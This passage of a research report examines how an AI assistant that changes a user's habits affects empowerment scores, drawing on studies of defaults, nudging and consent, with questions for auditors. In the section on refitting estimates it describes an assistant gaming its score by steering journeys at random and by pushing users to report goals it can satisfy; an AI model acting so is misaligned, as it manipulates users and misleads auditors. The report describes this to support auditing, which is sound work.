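The cost may instead reflect a mistake that the person would disown. Someone who never goes swimming because the idea doesn't occur to them in time hasn't saved any effort that they value. Goldin and Reck set θ to 0 for a pure bias towards the status quo. A person who overestimates the effort of choosing bears only part of the as-if cost. For present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future, θ equals the weight that the person gives to future benefits relative to immediate ones, so a person with a weight of 0.7 bears 70% of the as-if cost. If the cost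 is a mistake, a better habit can still help by improving outcomes, but a fall in the deviation cost is worth little or nothing by itself.

The third possibility is that the cost is only a modelling convenience. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, observe that economists can rationalise puzzling behaviour by adding an optimisation cost that has no bearing on welfare. A designer might likewise fit p0 and β to a person's past journeys because the formula predicts them well. As with a pure mistake, θ is 0, but here the predicted success rates are doubtful too. The traveller may go to the office so often to help a colleague who depends on them, a goal missing from the designer's list. The formula would count these journeys as habit, and the assistant would try to correct them. An auditor who suspects this needs to measure whether people reach their goals more often, rather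 than rely on the model's figures.

Some changes of habit are gains under every interpretation, and others under none. The table gives the calculated effects of five changes in the four-destination example. The last change replaces an even habit with a daily visit to the community centre, which serves every goal moderately well.

| Change of habit | How often the office is the goal | Expected utility | Deviation cost | When the person gains |
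|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% office to even | 25% of days | +0.233 | +0.053 | For any θ |
| 85% office to even | 60% of days | +0.070 | +0.142 | If θ is below 0.49 |
| 85% office to even | 85% of days | −0.047 | +0.206 | Never |
| 85% office to 97% office | 85% of days | −0.047 | −0.056 | If θ is above 0.83 |
| Even to community centre every day | 25% of days | −0.275 | −0.286 | If θ is above 0.96 |

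The last two changes raise the free-energy score even though the person achieves less. Both count as improvements only if nearly all of the deviation cost is a burden the person really bears, which is a strong assumption about someone's daily routine.

The score can also leave out burdens on the person. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied reports that compare a household's energy use with that of others. The reports increased social welfare, but by less than conventional evaluations would suggest, because those evaluations ignore significant costs to the recipients. Comparing free-energy scores before and after a change of habit similarly leaves out the effort of acquiring the new habit and the annoyance of the assistant's prompts.

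### What the economics of defaults adds

An assistant could also help by asking the traveller each morning where they want to go. Suppose answering makes the traveller decide fully, so that they always reach the right place. With the 85% office habit and equally frequent goals, the average deviation cost is then 0.751. Asking is better than leaving the traveller alone if θ is below 0.69, and better than giving them an even habit if θ is below 0.27. A well-designed prompt might also make the decision easier, which would strengthen the case for asking.

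Goldin and Reck prove more generally that making everyone choose is the best policy available if θ is low enough and the worst if θ is high enough, unless everyone in the population wants the same thing. In their data from one employer's 401(k) plan, the dividing line is 8% of the as-if cost, or about $160 for the median employee, assuming that employees save the right amount when they do choose. Below that figure, the employer should induce people to choose. Above it, the employer should preset the contribution rate that the fewest people will reject.

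It is hard to establish where a given person lies relative to such a line. According to Goldin and Reck, we can infer people's preferences and the size of the as-if cost from their choices, but not how much of that cost they bear. They cite studies, often of health insurance, that estimate the cost of switching at thousands of dollars when they ignore inattention and hundreds when they account for it. This suggests that large as-if costs partly reflect inattention rather than hassle, but it doesn't settle whether having to pay attention is itself a burden.

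Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, are more optimistic that evidence about how people think could settle such questions. They fitted several theories of preset options to data on employees' contributions. For theories based on procrastination or inattention, the best preset hardly depended on how much of the as-if cost they counted. One reason, in their model of people who know they procrastinate, is that high costs mostly deter people from changing their contribution rate, so few people incur them. But when they considered all the theories and standards of welfare together, almost any preset could be the best.

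Goldin and Reck say these results are stable because the set of policies is limited. θ tends not to matter much when the employer can only pick a sensible preset, but it becomes decisive once the employer can require a choice. An assistant that can talk to its user can also require a choice, so θ is harder to ignore.

Seeing what people choose when they have to decide can help to identify a mistake. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial firm that at first required new staff to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The firm later switched to requiring staff to phone if they wanted to enrol. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher under the first system, and employees immediately chose savings rates that similar colleagues under the second took up to 30 months to reach. If people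 make the same choice on their own much later, they probably didn't want the delay. But enrolling takes effort, and a busy person may sensibly wait for a convenient moment.

In the accompanying model, requiring people to choose is best when they procrastinate heavily and their ideal savings rates differ widely. A preset near the middle is best when they procrastinate less and have similar ideal rates. Carroll and colleagues add that a preset is also better when people know too little to choose well. The traveller's goals vary from day to day much as savings goals vary between employees. By analogy, an assistant has a better case for asking when those goals are varied, and for shaping a habit when one goal dominates and the habit doesn't serve it.

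The model measures welfare by people's long-run preferences and treats present bias as an error. Bernheim and colleagues call this choice controversial, because people may overintellectualise distant decisions and properly appreciate an experience only while they are having it. A traveller who plans on Sunday to swim three times that week, then skips the pool on Wednesday, may have judged better on Sunday, or may have forgotten then how cold the water is. An assistant that changes the traveller's habits to fit the Sunday plan is favouring the long-run preference.

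### Consent

Two travellers can have the same goals, the same habits before and after, and the same rise in score, even though one asked for help getting out of a rut and the other never knew anything was happening. Neither score with an explicit deviation cost distinguishes them. Someone who asks for help to swim more often also gives the assistant evidence about their goal weights and about which of their habits they disown. An assistant that acts without notice lacks that evidence, so an unannounced change is more likely to be a mistake, as well as more objectionable.

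Defenders of nudging point out that people often act against their own interests, and that a nudge can help them cheaply while leaving every option open. They add that many choices have to be presented in some way, so a designer who refuses to think about the presentation still influences people. Carroll and colleagues mention people who would welcome a benign third party making a time-consuming decision for them. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* lists Engelen, Levy and Schmidt among the philosophers who have recently defended nudging.

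Critics object to the way nudges work. Several of the definitions quoted in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describe them as exploiting mental shortcuts and biases rather than informing or persuading people. Callaway and colleagues, who favour nudges, acknowledge that many people dislike influences they are unaware of or cannot control. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises the complaint that people who would have chosen differently must spend time considering the matter to recover their full choice. It proposes that AI systems should ask questions that help people think, instead of steering them along predetermined paths.

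Both of the main defences are weaker for a default shift than for a preset. A pension form needs a rule for people who leave it blank, but an assistant can usually leave a person's habits alone. And although a default shift removes no options, it makes the old behaviour harder. For a traveller who wants to go to the office, the deviation cost rises from 0.042 under the 85% office habit to 0.286 under the even one. A person can reject an unwanted preset once, but has to work against an unwanted habit every day until it fades. An assistant that changes habits therefore needs clearer permission than an employer who chooses a preset.

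The critics' case doesn't rule out every change of habit. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes a nudge as a policy that makes people more likely to choose one action and less likely to choose the others, and concludes that the welfare effects of nudges seem impossible to evaluate out of context. Whether the person consents is part of that context. Callaway and colleagues suggest that an explicit objective would let users control how a system nudges them. An assistant could tell the traveller which habit it proposes to change, and in which direction, and let them refuse.

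Advance permission also has limits. Bernheim and colleagues considered letting workers commit in advance to making an active choice. For people who expect to procrastinate, this option made the preset's welfare effects more ambiguous, because workers would commit to a decision that seemed enormously burdensome when the time came. For people who wrongly believed they would act soon, it removed almost all the losses under every welfare standard the researchers applied. A user's agreement to a new habit is therefore better evidence of a real gain if the user confirms it after living with the habit for a while and can still withdraw.

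### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who knows that a gain came from a change of habit can ask:

- Where did the goal weights come from, and does the gain survive if the person supplies their own? If not, how far can the weights move before the gain becomes a loss?
- How often does the person now reach each goal? A higher average can hide a rare goal that they have stopped pursuing.
- How large does θ have to be, or how small, for the change to count as an improvement? A designer who cannot measure θ can still report the threshold.
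- Is there any sign of effort apart from the choices that the designer used to fit the model, such as slow decisions or complaints of tiredness? Did it diminish when the habit changed?
- Do people choose the new behaviour when they have time to think and the assistant isn't prompting them?
- Would asking the person have worked as well?
- Did the person request the change, or at least know about it? If they want their old habit back, will the assistant help them to restore it even though the score will fall?

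## Estimating the default from behaviour and dividing a gain between options and habits

The calculations so far are based on a known default policy for the traveller. An auditor has to estimate that policy from records of what the traveller did, and those records fit more than one default.

### Why choices alone do not reveal the default

In the model of limited rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to p0(a) exp(βU(a)), so behaviour depends only on the product of a habit factor and a utility factor. Dividing p0(a) by any positive number c(a) and adding (1/β) ln c(a) to U(a) leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses this freedom to assume a uniform default, and notes that nothing is lost because the reward function can absorb any other default.

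That matters a great deal for a score, though not for predicting behaviour. Take the traveller with the 85% office habit, four equally frequent goals and exp(β) = 21. On days when they want to swim, they go to the pool 52.5% of the time, the office 42.5% and each of the other two places 2.5%. The habit could explain this. Alternatively, the traveller could have no habit but get 0.93 from being at the office on any day, on top of the 1 they get from reaching the day's goal, perhaps because a colleague there depends on them. Both explanations predict exactly the same journeys for all four goals.

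If the least valued place has a utility of zero, the free-energy score is 0.408 under the first explanation and 0.937 under the second. This difference is partly an artefact, because adding a constant to every utility changes the score but not the choices. The best change for the assistant to make also differs between the explanations, wherever the zero is set. Under the first, the best change is to make the habit even, which adds 0.180 to the score. Under the second, the habit is already even, and the best change is to make the traveller go to the office every day, which adds 0.244.

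More records of the same kind would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and habits). For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so even an observer who can predict the person perfectly cannot tell from behaviour alone what the person wants. Three extreme pairs always fit: a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, a person who wants exactly what they do, and a person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action. An assistant that acts on one of the compatible reward functions cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

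Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. A short program can build each extreme pair from the behaviour itself, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour it has to produce. Both results depend on using a reasonable programming language to measure length. A sensible account of someone's biases is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, but this is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation cannot supply.

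The four-destination example makes such an assumption by treating a place as worth 1 if it is the day's goal and 0 otherwise. Under this assumption, the records determine the default. On swimming days, the traveller goes to the office 17 times as often as to the library. Neither is the goal, so the whole ratio must come from habit, and it matches the default probabilities of 0.85 for the office and 0.05 for the library. An auditor who accepts a score of this kind should ask which assumption about utility produced the default and whether the users agree with it.

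### Separating habit from utility by experiment

Varying the resource parameter β can help, because time pressure should lower it and push a person back towards p0. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested this on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and participants had to colour three central circles so that at least one matched in every patch. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, participants did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing how long each would last.

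When people had less time to answer, their answers moved towards the ones they gave most often overall. The model with a default policy fitted the choices with an average error of 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 bits for a model without one. The fitted β rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time allowed. Several time limits were needed to tell the two models apart. With only one, the utilities could have accounted for the default, as in Levine's argument, and both models would have fitted equally well.

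The experiment supports the formula as a description of hurried choice, but it is a weaker guide to measuring a habit. Ortega and Stocker set the default equal to each participant's average choices across the test trials, rather than estimating it independently, and then fitted β and the utilities. A habit that serves the person badly would show up in the mismatch term KL(π̄‖p0), but this choice of default makes that term zero by construction. The model in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* has the same property, because it defines the default as the average of the person's policy across situations.

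On average, the traveller goes to the office 57% of the time and to each other place 14% of the time. A designer who takes these averages as the default and keeps the utilities at 1 and 0 gets a score of 0.541 instead of the true 0.408. The designer can detect this error because the model then predicts that the traveller reaches the pool on 78% of swimming days, when the true figure is 52.5%. If the designer also refits the utilities, the predictions match the behaviour and no longer show that the default is wrong.

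Ortega and Stocker also had to fix the scale and zero of utility by convention, because infinitely many combinations of β and utilities fit equally well. For example, doubling β and halving every utility leaves behaviour unchanged but halves the free-energy score. They set the zero by subtracting each puzzle's free-energy score from its utilities. If a designer did the same for each goal, every user would score zero at the reference value of β.

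An auditor can still borrow the experimental idea by comparing a person's hurried choices with their unhurried ones. If the traveller, when hurried, goes to the office even on days when they would choose the pool after a minute's thought, habit explains the hurried choice better than a liking for the office does. The evidence from puzzles covers defaults that people formed in an hour or two of practice, so it is uncertain how well the method works for habits formed over many years.

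### When the estimate moves and the person does not

A measured default can change because the person has changed or because the designer has refitted the estimate to journeys that the assistant helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of the second kind of change, in which acting on a prediction alters the data on which the predictor is later judged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which someone fits a model and deploying it shifts the distribution of the data. One of its examples is a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road jams.

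Repeated refitting can converge to a stable estimate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining to converge to a stable model whose loss is nearly as small as possible. However, a stable estimate can still be wrong about the person. Suppose a navigation app suggests the office every morning because it is the traveller's most frequent destination, and the traveller accepts without thinking on 30% of mornings. The traveller then goes to the office on 70% of mornings, up from 57%. Each refit gives an estimate of 70%, which matches the records, but the traveller's own default is still 57%.

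Accuracy is a poor test of whether an assistant has influenced its data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, and that such predictions are often undesirable.

An assistant rewarded for the score would have an incentive to exploit this loop. Suppose that on the same 30% of mornings it suggests the library, the pool or the friend's house at random, regardless of what the traveller wants. The recorded destinations become more even, with 40% for the office and 20% for each of the other three places. If a designer estimates the default from these frequencies and leaves the utilities at 1 and 0, the score rises from 0.541 to 0.577, even though the traveller's habits haven't changed and no road has opened. The share of days on which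 the traveller reaches the place they want falls from 64% to 52%.

Refitting the utilities carries a similar risk. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like the products. They add that an assistant unsure of what a person wants can expect to gain by overriding those wants. It only has to give a small probability to a reward function that is easy to satisfy, then push the person into behaviour that satisfies it without doing too badly on the more likely reward function.

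The simplest safeguard is to record whether the assistant influenced each journey and to estimate the default only from journeys it did not influence. This is harder when the assistant is always present, which is one reason to consider freezing the estimate before deployment.

### Dividing the gain

Suppose the auditor has two estimates of the default, one from before the assistant arrived and one from after, both made by the same method from uninfluenced journeys. The score rose, and the auditor wants to know how much of the rise came from new options and how much from new habits. To find out, the auditor holds the utilities, the goal weights and β fixed and computes the score for all four combinations of old or new options with the old or new default.

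Suppose the traveller in the four-destination example starts with the road to the friend's house closed and a habit of choosing the office 85% of the time, and ends with every road open and a habit of choosing each destination equally often. The total gain in measured empowerment is 0.237.

| | Old default (85% office) | New default (25% each place) | Gain from the new default |
|---|---|---|---|
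| Road closed | 0.351 | 0.441 | 0.090 |
| Road open | 0.408 | 0.589 | 0.180 |
| Gain from opening the road | 0.057 | 0.147 | |

If the auditor counts the road first, the road accounts for 0.057 of the gain and the habit for the remaining 0.180. If the auditor counts the habit first, the habit accounts for 0.090 and the road for 0.147. The habit's share of the gain is therefore about three quarters in the first order and well under half in the second.

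The order matters because opening the road and making the habit even each add more to the score once the other is done. Moving from an 85% default to an even one lowers the office goal's contribution to the score by 0.090 and raises that of each other reachable goal by the same amount. This gives two gains and one loss when the road is closed, and three gains and one loss when it is open.

Of the gain, 0.090 appears only when both changes happen. Averaging over the two possible orders of the changes splits this amount equally between them, which brings their total contributions to 0.102 for options and 0.135 for habit. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. If β also changed, for instance because the assistant made decisions easier, the auditor would average over the six possible orders of the three changes.

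An average is useful for a summary, but practical questions require the separate figures. A regulator who asks what the assistant would have achieved without changing anyone's habits needs 0.057. A user who asks what they would lose today if the road closed again, with their habit unchanged, needs 0.147. An auditor should report both orders, especially when the designer has reported only one.

The procedure has a gap when an option is entirely new, because the old default has no probability for it. In the example, the traveller still set out for the friend's house 5% of the time while the road was closed, so the old default included that journey. If the auditor assigns a new place a probability of zero, opening it adds nothing when counted first, and the change in habit, counted second, gets all the credit. Any other figure is a guess about how often the person would have thought of the place,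 so the auditor should show how the division changes with that guess.

The confounding of habit and utility also affects every number in the table. If the traveller went to the office for the colleague's sake, the old default was not 85%.

### Withdrawing the assistant

Switching the assistant off, while leaving open every road it opened, can show whether the person's habit has changed without an estimate of the default. The traveller should still reach the pool on about 87.5% of swimming days if their habit has become even, but the rate should return to about 52.5% if the default never moved and the assistant was only prompting them. These figures come from the model, but the comparison needs only a record of what the person wanted and where they went.

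With 20 swimming days and a cut-off at 15 visits to the pool, an auditor would mistake one case for the other about 3 to 4% of the time. If swimming is the goal on a quarter of days, the test takes about 80 days, during which a new habit might fade. The model predicts the same rates for the library and the friend's house, so pooling the three goals shortens the test to about four weeks.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a pre-registered withdrawal test of an AI assistant. Over seven days, 61 college students worked on creative tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without, with a follow-up 30 days later. Students with ChatGPT performed better throughout the five days they used it, but their performance fell back to baseline when they worked without it on the seventh day and at the follow-up. ChatGPT also made the content of their work more alike, and this effect remained after they stopped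 using it.

An auditor should measure more than performance, because the students' performance returned to normal while their ideas remained similar to one another's. The lasting similarity could reflect a change in what the students thought of first, which would be a default shift. But people's ideas can become more alike without any one person's range of ideas narrowing, and the sample was small.

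The persistence of a behaviour also does not show what caused it. A person may keep going to the pool because they made friends there, which changes what they want rather than their default. A comparison group that never had the assistant, as in the creativity experiment, helps to rule out changes in season or circumstance as the cause. If the assistant itself was the new option, for example because it drove the traveller to the friend's house, switching it off also removes that option. The auditor then has to provide the same transport another way before drawing conclusions about habit.

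### A floor computed from interaction logs

Another check uses only records of what people wanted and what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow, which is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. For the traveller, whose roads are reliable, it equals I(G;A). They prove that goal revelation cannot exceed the person's empowerment, because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions, and channel capacity is a maximum over ways of acting that include the person's actual one. They also prove a lower limit on goal revelation that strictly increases with Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power. In the proof, the observer guesses whichever goal was satisfied, and Fano's inequality converts the rate of correct guesses into information.

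An auditor cannot read that lower limit off a log, because it depends on how well people would do if they pursued goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second one, the satisfaction floor, from two averages. Efficacy, P, is the share of episodes in which the person's goal is satisfied. Specificity, K, is the average number of candidate goals that an episode satisfies, intended or not. With N equally likely candidate goals,

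goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

The right-hand side is the KL divergence, in bits, between the success rate when each episode is matched with the goal the person had and the success rate when it is matched with a goal drawn at random. The proof reduces each pair of goal and episode to a yes or no, depending on whether the episode satisfied the goal. This reduction cannot raise the divergence, so the result is a lower bound. The candidate goals may overlap.

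Each of the traveller's journeys satisfies exactly one goal, so K is 1. Under the 85% habit with every road open, efficacy is 64% and the floor is 0.49 bits, below the true goal revelation of 0.69 bits. Under the even habit, efficacy is 87.5%, and the floor and the true value are both 1.26 bits. The improvement therefore shows up in the floor, which can be calculated without estimating p0, β or utility.

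It does not identify the cause. A traveller who already has an even habit but cannot reach the friend's house has an efficacy of 66% and a floor of 0.60 bits. Opening the road also raises these to 87.5% and 1.26 bits. In the log, this option expansion looks almost the same as a default shift that raises efficacy from 64%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also split the observer's remaining uncertainty into two parts, but this split does not reliably separate habits from options. The first part arises when different goals lead to the same behaviour, and the second when different behaviours lead to indistinguishable events. An 85% office habit still produces a different set of probabilities for each goal, so the whole shortfall goes into the second part. A habit shows up in the first part only if the person follows it without exception.

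The satisfaction floor can be high even when an interface always fails. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that, 90% of the time, delivers the goal the person pursues and otherwise delivers nothing. They then swap the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. The person never gets what they want, yet goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still tell which goal the person had. The formula gives a satisfaction floor of 0.65 bits for the working interface and 0.86 for the swapped one. An auditor must therefore check that P is above K/N, meaning that people satisfy their goals more often than they would by chance.

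A low floor can mislead in the opposite direction. If one place satisfied every goal, someone who went there daily would always succeed, but K would equal N and the floor would be zero.

The paper's simulations test the first lower limit but not the satisfaction floor. They cover 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. In every situation, the quantities fell in the order the proof requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the lower limit was 0.274. When the situations were compared in groups of 50, the one with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in only 58% of groups. The set-up favoured agreement because every outcome was somebody's possible goal and no connections were swapped. Neither the proofs nor the simulations use records from a deployed assistant.

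To use the floor, an auditor has to know which goal the person was pursuing in each episode, and usually has to ask. The floor covers only the goals on the designer's list. The formula also assumes that all goals are equally frequent, so an auditor whose users want to go to the office on 85% of days must first reweight the episodes. Because both statistics are averages, the floor can rise while one goal becomes harder to reach, so the auditor should also check each goal's success rate separately.

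If people are asked about their goals, an assistant rewarded for a high floor could also encourage them to report, or to adopt, whichever goal it was about to satisfy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement, and recommend using the floor only for monitoring, not for training.

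## How far preset options and choice layouts move people

An assistant can influence a person's default policy only indirectly, for example by filling in a destination before the traveller opens the app, putting one place at the top of a list, or making one journey quicker to book than the others. How much it can change the policy depends on how strongly such arrangements affect people's choices and how much of the effect remains after the arrangements are removed. Economists and psychologists have measured the immediate effect many times, mostly with pensions, organ donation, food and energy use, but far fewer studies have followed people afterwards.

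### Pensions and organ donation

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees who joined a company before and after it began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k) plan. Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of the new employees also kept the preset contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked, and often missed part of the employer's matching contribution as a result. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the preset as investment advice.

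In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein ran an online experiment that asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% consented when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when the question had no preset answer. Compared with the neutral question, the opt-out preset raised consent by only 3 percentage points, while the opt-in preset lowered it by 37. Most of the difference between the two presets therefore came from people who didn't opt in but would have consented if asked the neutral question.

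Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates across European countries. Rates ranged from 4% to 28% in the four opt-in countries, and from 86% to almost 100% in the seven opt-out countries. The opt-out figures count everyone who did nothing as consenting, so they partly reflect the legal rule rather than people's behaviour. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate. An auditor should likewise check what users did, not only which setting they were left with.

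### Pooled estimates and publication bias

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 58 studies of presets, with 73,675 participants in total. On average, a preset moved decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a summary, Columbia Business School describes this as people choosing the preselected one of two options 27% more often. That figure is best read as 27 percentage points, because the usual conversion from standard deviations to odds takes an option from 50% to about 77%.

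The results varied widely around that average. White et al. (2021) note in *The Limits of Defaults* that 98% of the variation comes from differences between the studies and the rest from sampling error, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. Presets worked better in consumer choices and when people took them as a recommendation.

Time pressure may explain some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which a preset helped most when people had little time to decide. With more time, its advantage was trivial or absent. Similarly, Ortega and Stocker found that hurried people fall back on their most frequent answers. However, a recent review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, cites evidence that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide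 automatically or deliberately, and that telling them about the nudge makes no difference.

The evidence on nudges in general is more contested. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. The summary *How well do nudges work* reports that nudges that change the structure of a decision, such as presets, worked better than those that provide information, and that about 15% of interventions may backfire.

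Researchers are more likely to publish positive results than null ones, so a plain average of published studies tends to be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of this bias. The table gives the resulting estimates in standard deviations.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise estimate per study |
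|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, including presets | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues call the evidence for structure nudges undecided. The full data were about equally probable with and without an average effect. The most precise estimates alone were about three times as probable with an average effect as without one. The interval around the 0.23 estimate is wide, running from 0 to 0.49.

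Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still name presets as one of the few exceptions to their scepticism, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Neither reanalysis gives a corrected figure for presets alone. The 0.12 for the structure category also includes other layout changes, so it is probably too low for presets, while the 0.68 from Jachimowicz and colleagues may well be too high.

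Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the models behind the near-zero estimates assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive and many are small, fitting that curve puts the average near zero and implies many unpublished negative results. The data would also fit a lopsided distribution in which most nudges do little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Without the bell-curve assumption, the post estimates an average effect of 0.37 for positive results, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.60. That average excludes negative results, so a designer shouldn't expect an untested nudge to match it.

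An assistant can test ideas, though, and keep the layout that works best, so the spread of effects may matter more than the average. Replication Index puts the standard deviation of true effects at about 0.3 in Maier and colleagues' model and 0.5 in the model with an average of −0.01. If effects followed a bell curve in each model, the best of ten nudges drawn at random would have an expected effect of about 0.5 under the first model and 0.76 under the second. This calculation is generous to the assistant because it assumes that the assistant can measure each effect exactly. Much of the spread also probably comes from differences between behaviours and populations, not between layouts for the same choice.

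Newer syntheses have not resolved the dispute. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 analysis by Hu, Xia and colleagues that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost zero after a correction for small studies' tendency to report larger effects. This correction can overshoot. Structure nudges averaged 0.40 before the correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives and training in decision skills as well as nudges. Across 269 meta-analyses, the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after adjustment for publication bias.

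### Effects outside academic journals

Nudges have smaller effects when governments use them at scale. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that trials by two government nudge units raised take-up of the intended behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The government sample is less open to publication bias because it includes unpublished trials too, but it excludes changes to preset options. Its 126 trials, which reached over 23 million people, mostly tested clearer wording, reminders and comparisons with other people in official messages. The 1.4 points are therefore a better guide to the effect of an assistant sending messages than to the effect of it filling in a destination in advance.

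Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, argue that the 8.7 figure includes invalid tests and averages results that are not comparable. Standardised effects can also mislead. The largest effect that Replication Index found in the nudge data, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who finished their main course all had the same recorded consumption, which made the standard deviation very small. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80 standard deviations. An auditor should ask for the percentage-point change in the share of people who chose each option before converting anything into a score.

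In layouts without a preset, changing how much effort an option takes appears to move people more than changing how it is presented. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) cites a meta-analysis of healthy eating in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive displays.

### Why people stay with a preset

Johnson, who worked on both the organ donation study and the meta-analysis of presets, offers two familiar explanations in an article from Columbia Business School. Changing a preset takes effort, and people may see the preset as an implied recommendation. The preset may also become a reference point, so that people treat it as what they already have and giving it up feels like a loss.

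*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a field experiment with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which introduced a savings account linked to salaries. A lottery set each employee's preset contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, and the employer's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of whatever the employee saved. Two months later, employees with the 5% preset were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing than those with the 0% preset. The 5% preset had about the same effect on participation as the 50% match.

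Employees could see that an open lottery had set their default, so they had no reason to take it as a recommendation. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose to contribute 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%, which suggests that few people thought the preset rate was ideal. Switching also took little physical effort, since employees only had to speak to, call or text the personnel department. Text messages and surveys that drew attention to the account led to no significant switching. On the first payday, when employees had a clear reason to notice the deduction, 2.3% changed their contribution.

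The evidence better supported two explanations, present bias and the difficulty of the decision. Employees who put too much weight on the present were more likely to stay with their preset. Of the interventions, only a thorough financial consultation got people to switch, and switching was most closely associated with the part that helped employees work out how much they would save at different contribution rates. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to think the decision through and so kept putting it off. They did not test the reference-point explanation. Inattention or perceived advice may matter more elsewhere, as perceived advice apparently did for Madrian and Shea's employees.

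How a preset could affect a habit depends on why people keep it. If they are putting off a decision, the preset doesn't change what they would think of first, so the traveller would return to the office as soon as the app stopped filling in the pool. If they take the preset as advice, they may still believe the option is good after the preset is gone. Their choices would then change because of what they believe about utility, but an auditor who assumed fixed utilities would record a change of default policy.

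### What remains after a preset ends

Most research on presets measures only the choice that the preset directly affects, as NBER's *Long-Term Effects of Time-of-Day Pricing Experiments* observes. Pension plans are a poor guide to habits because an enrolled employee saves every month without doing anything, whereas going to the pool takes a new action each time. In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) used several years of records from three large firms to study how automatic enrolment affects participation and saving. Such records can show how long people remain enrolled, but someone who is still enrolled after three years may never have thought about it again.

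In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues studied a preset that led to repeated decisions. In a large randomised trial, an electricity supplier invited some households to join a plan whose prices varied over the day, and placed others on the plan unless they opted out. Opting out took a phone call or a few clicks. More than 70% of the sample were passive customers, who stayed on the plan when the supplier placed them there but would not have joined it themselves. These customers still used less electricity when prices were higher.

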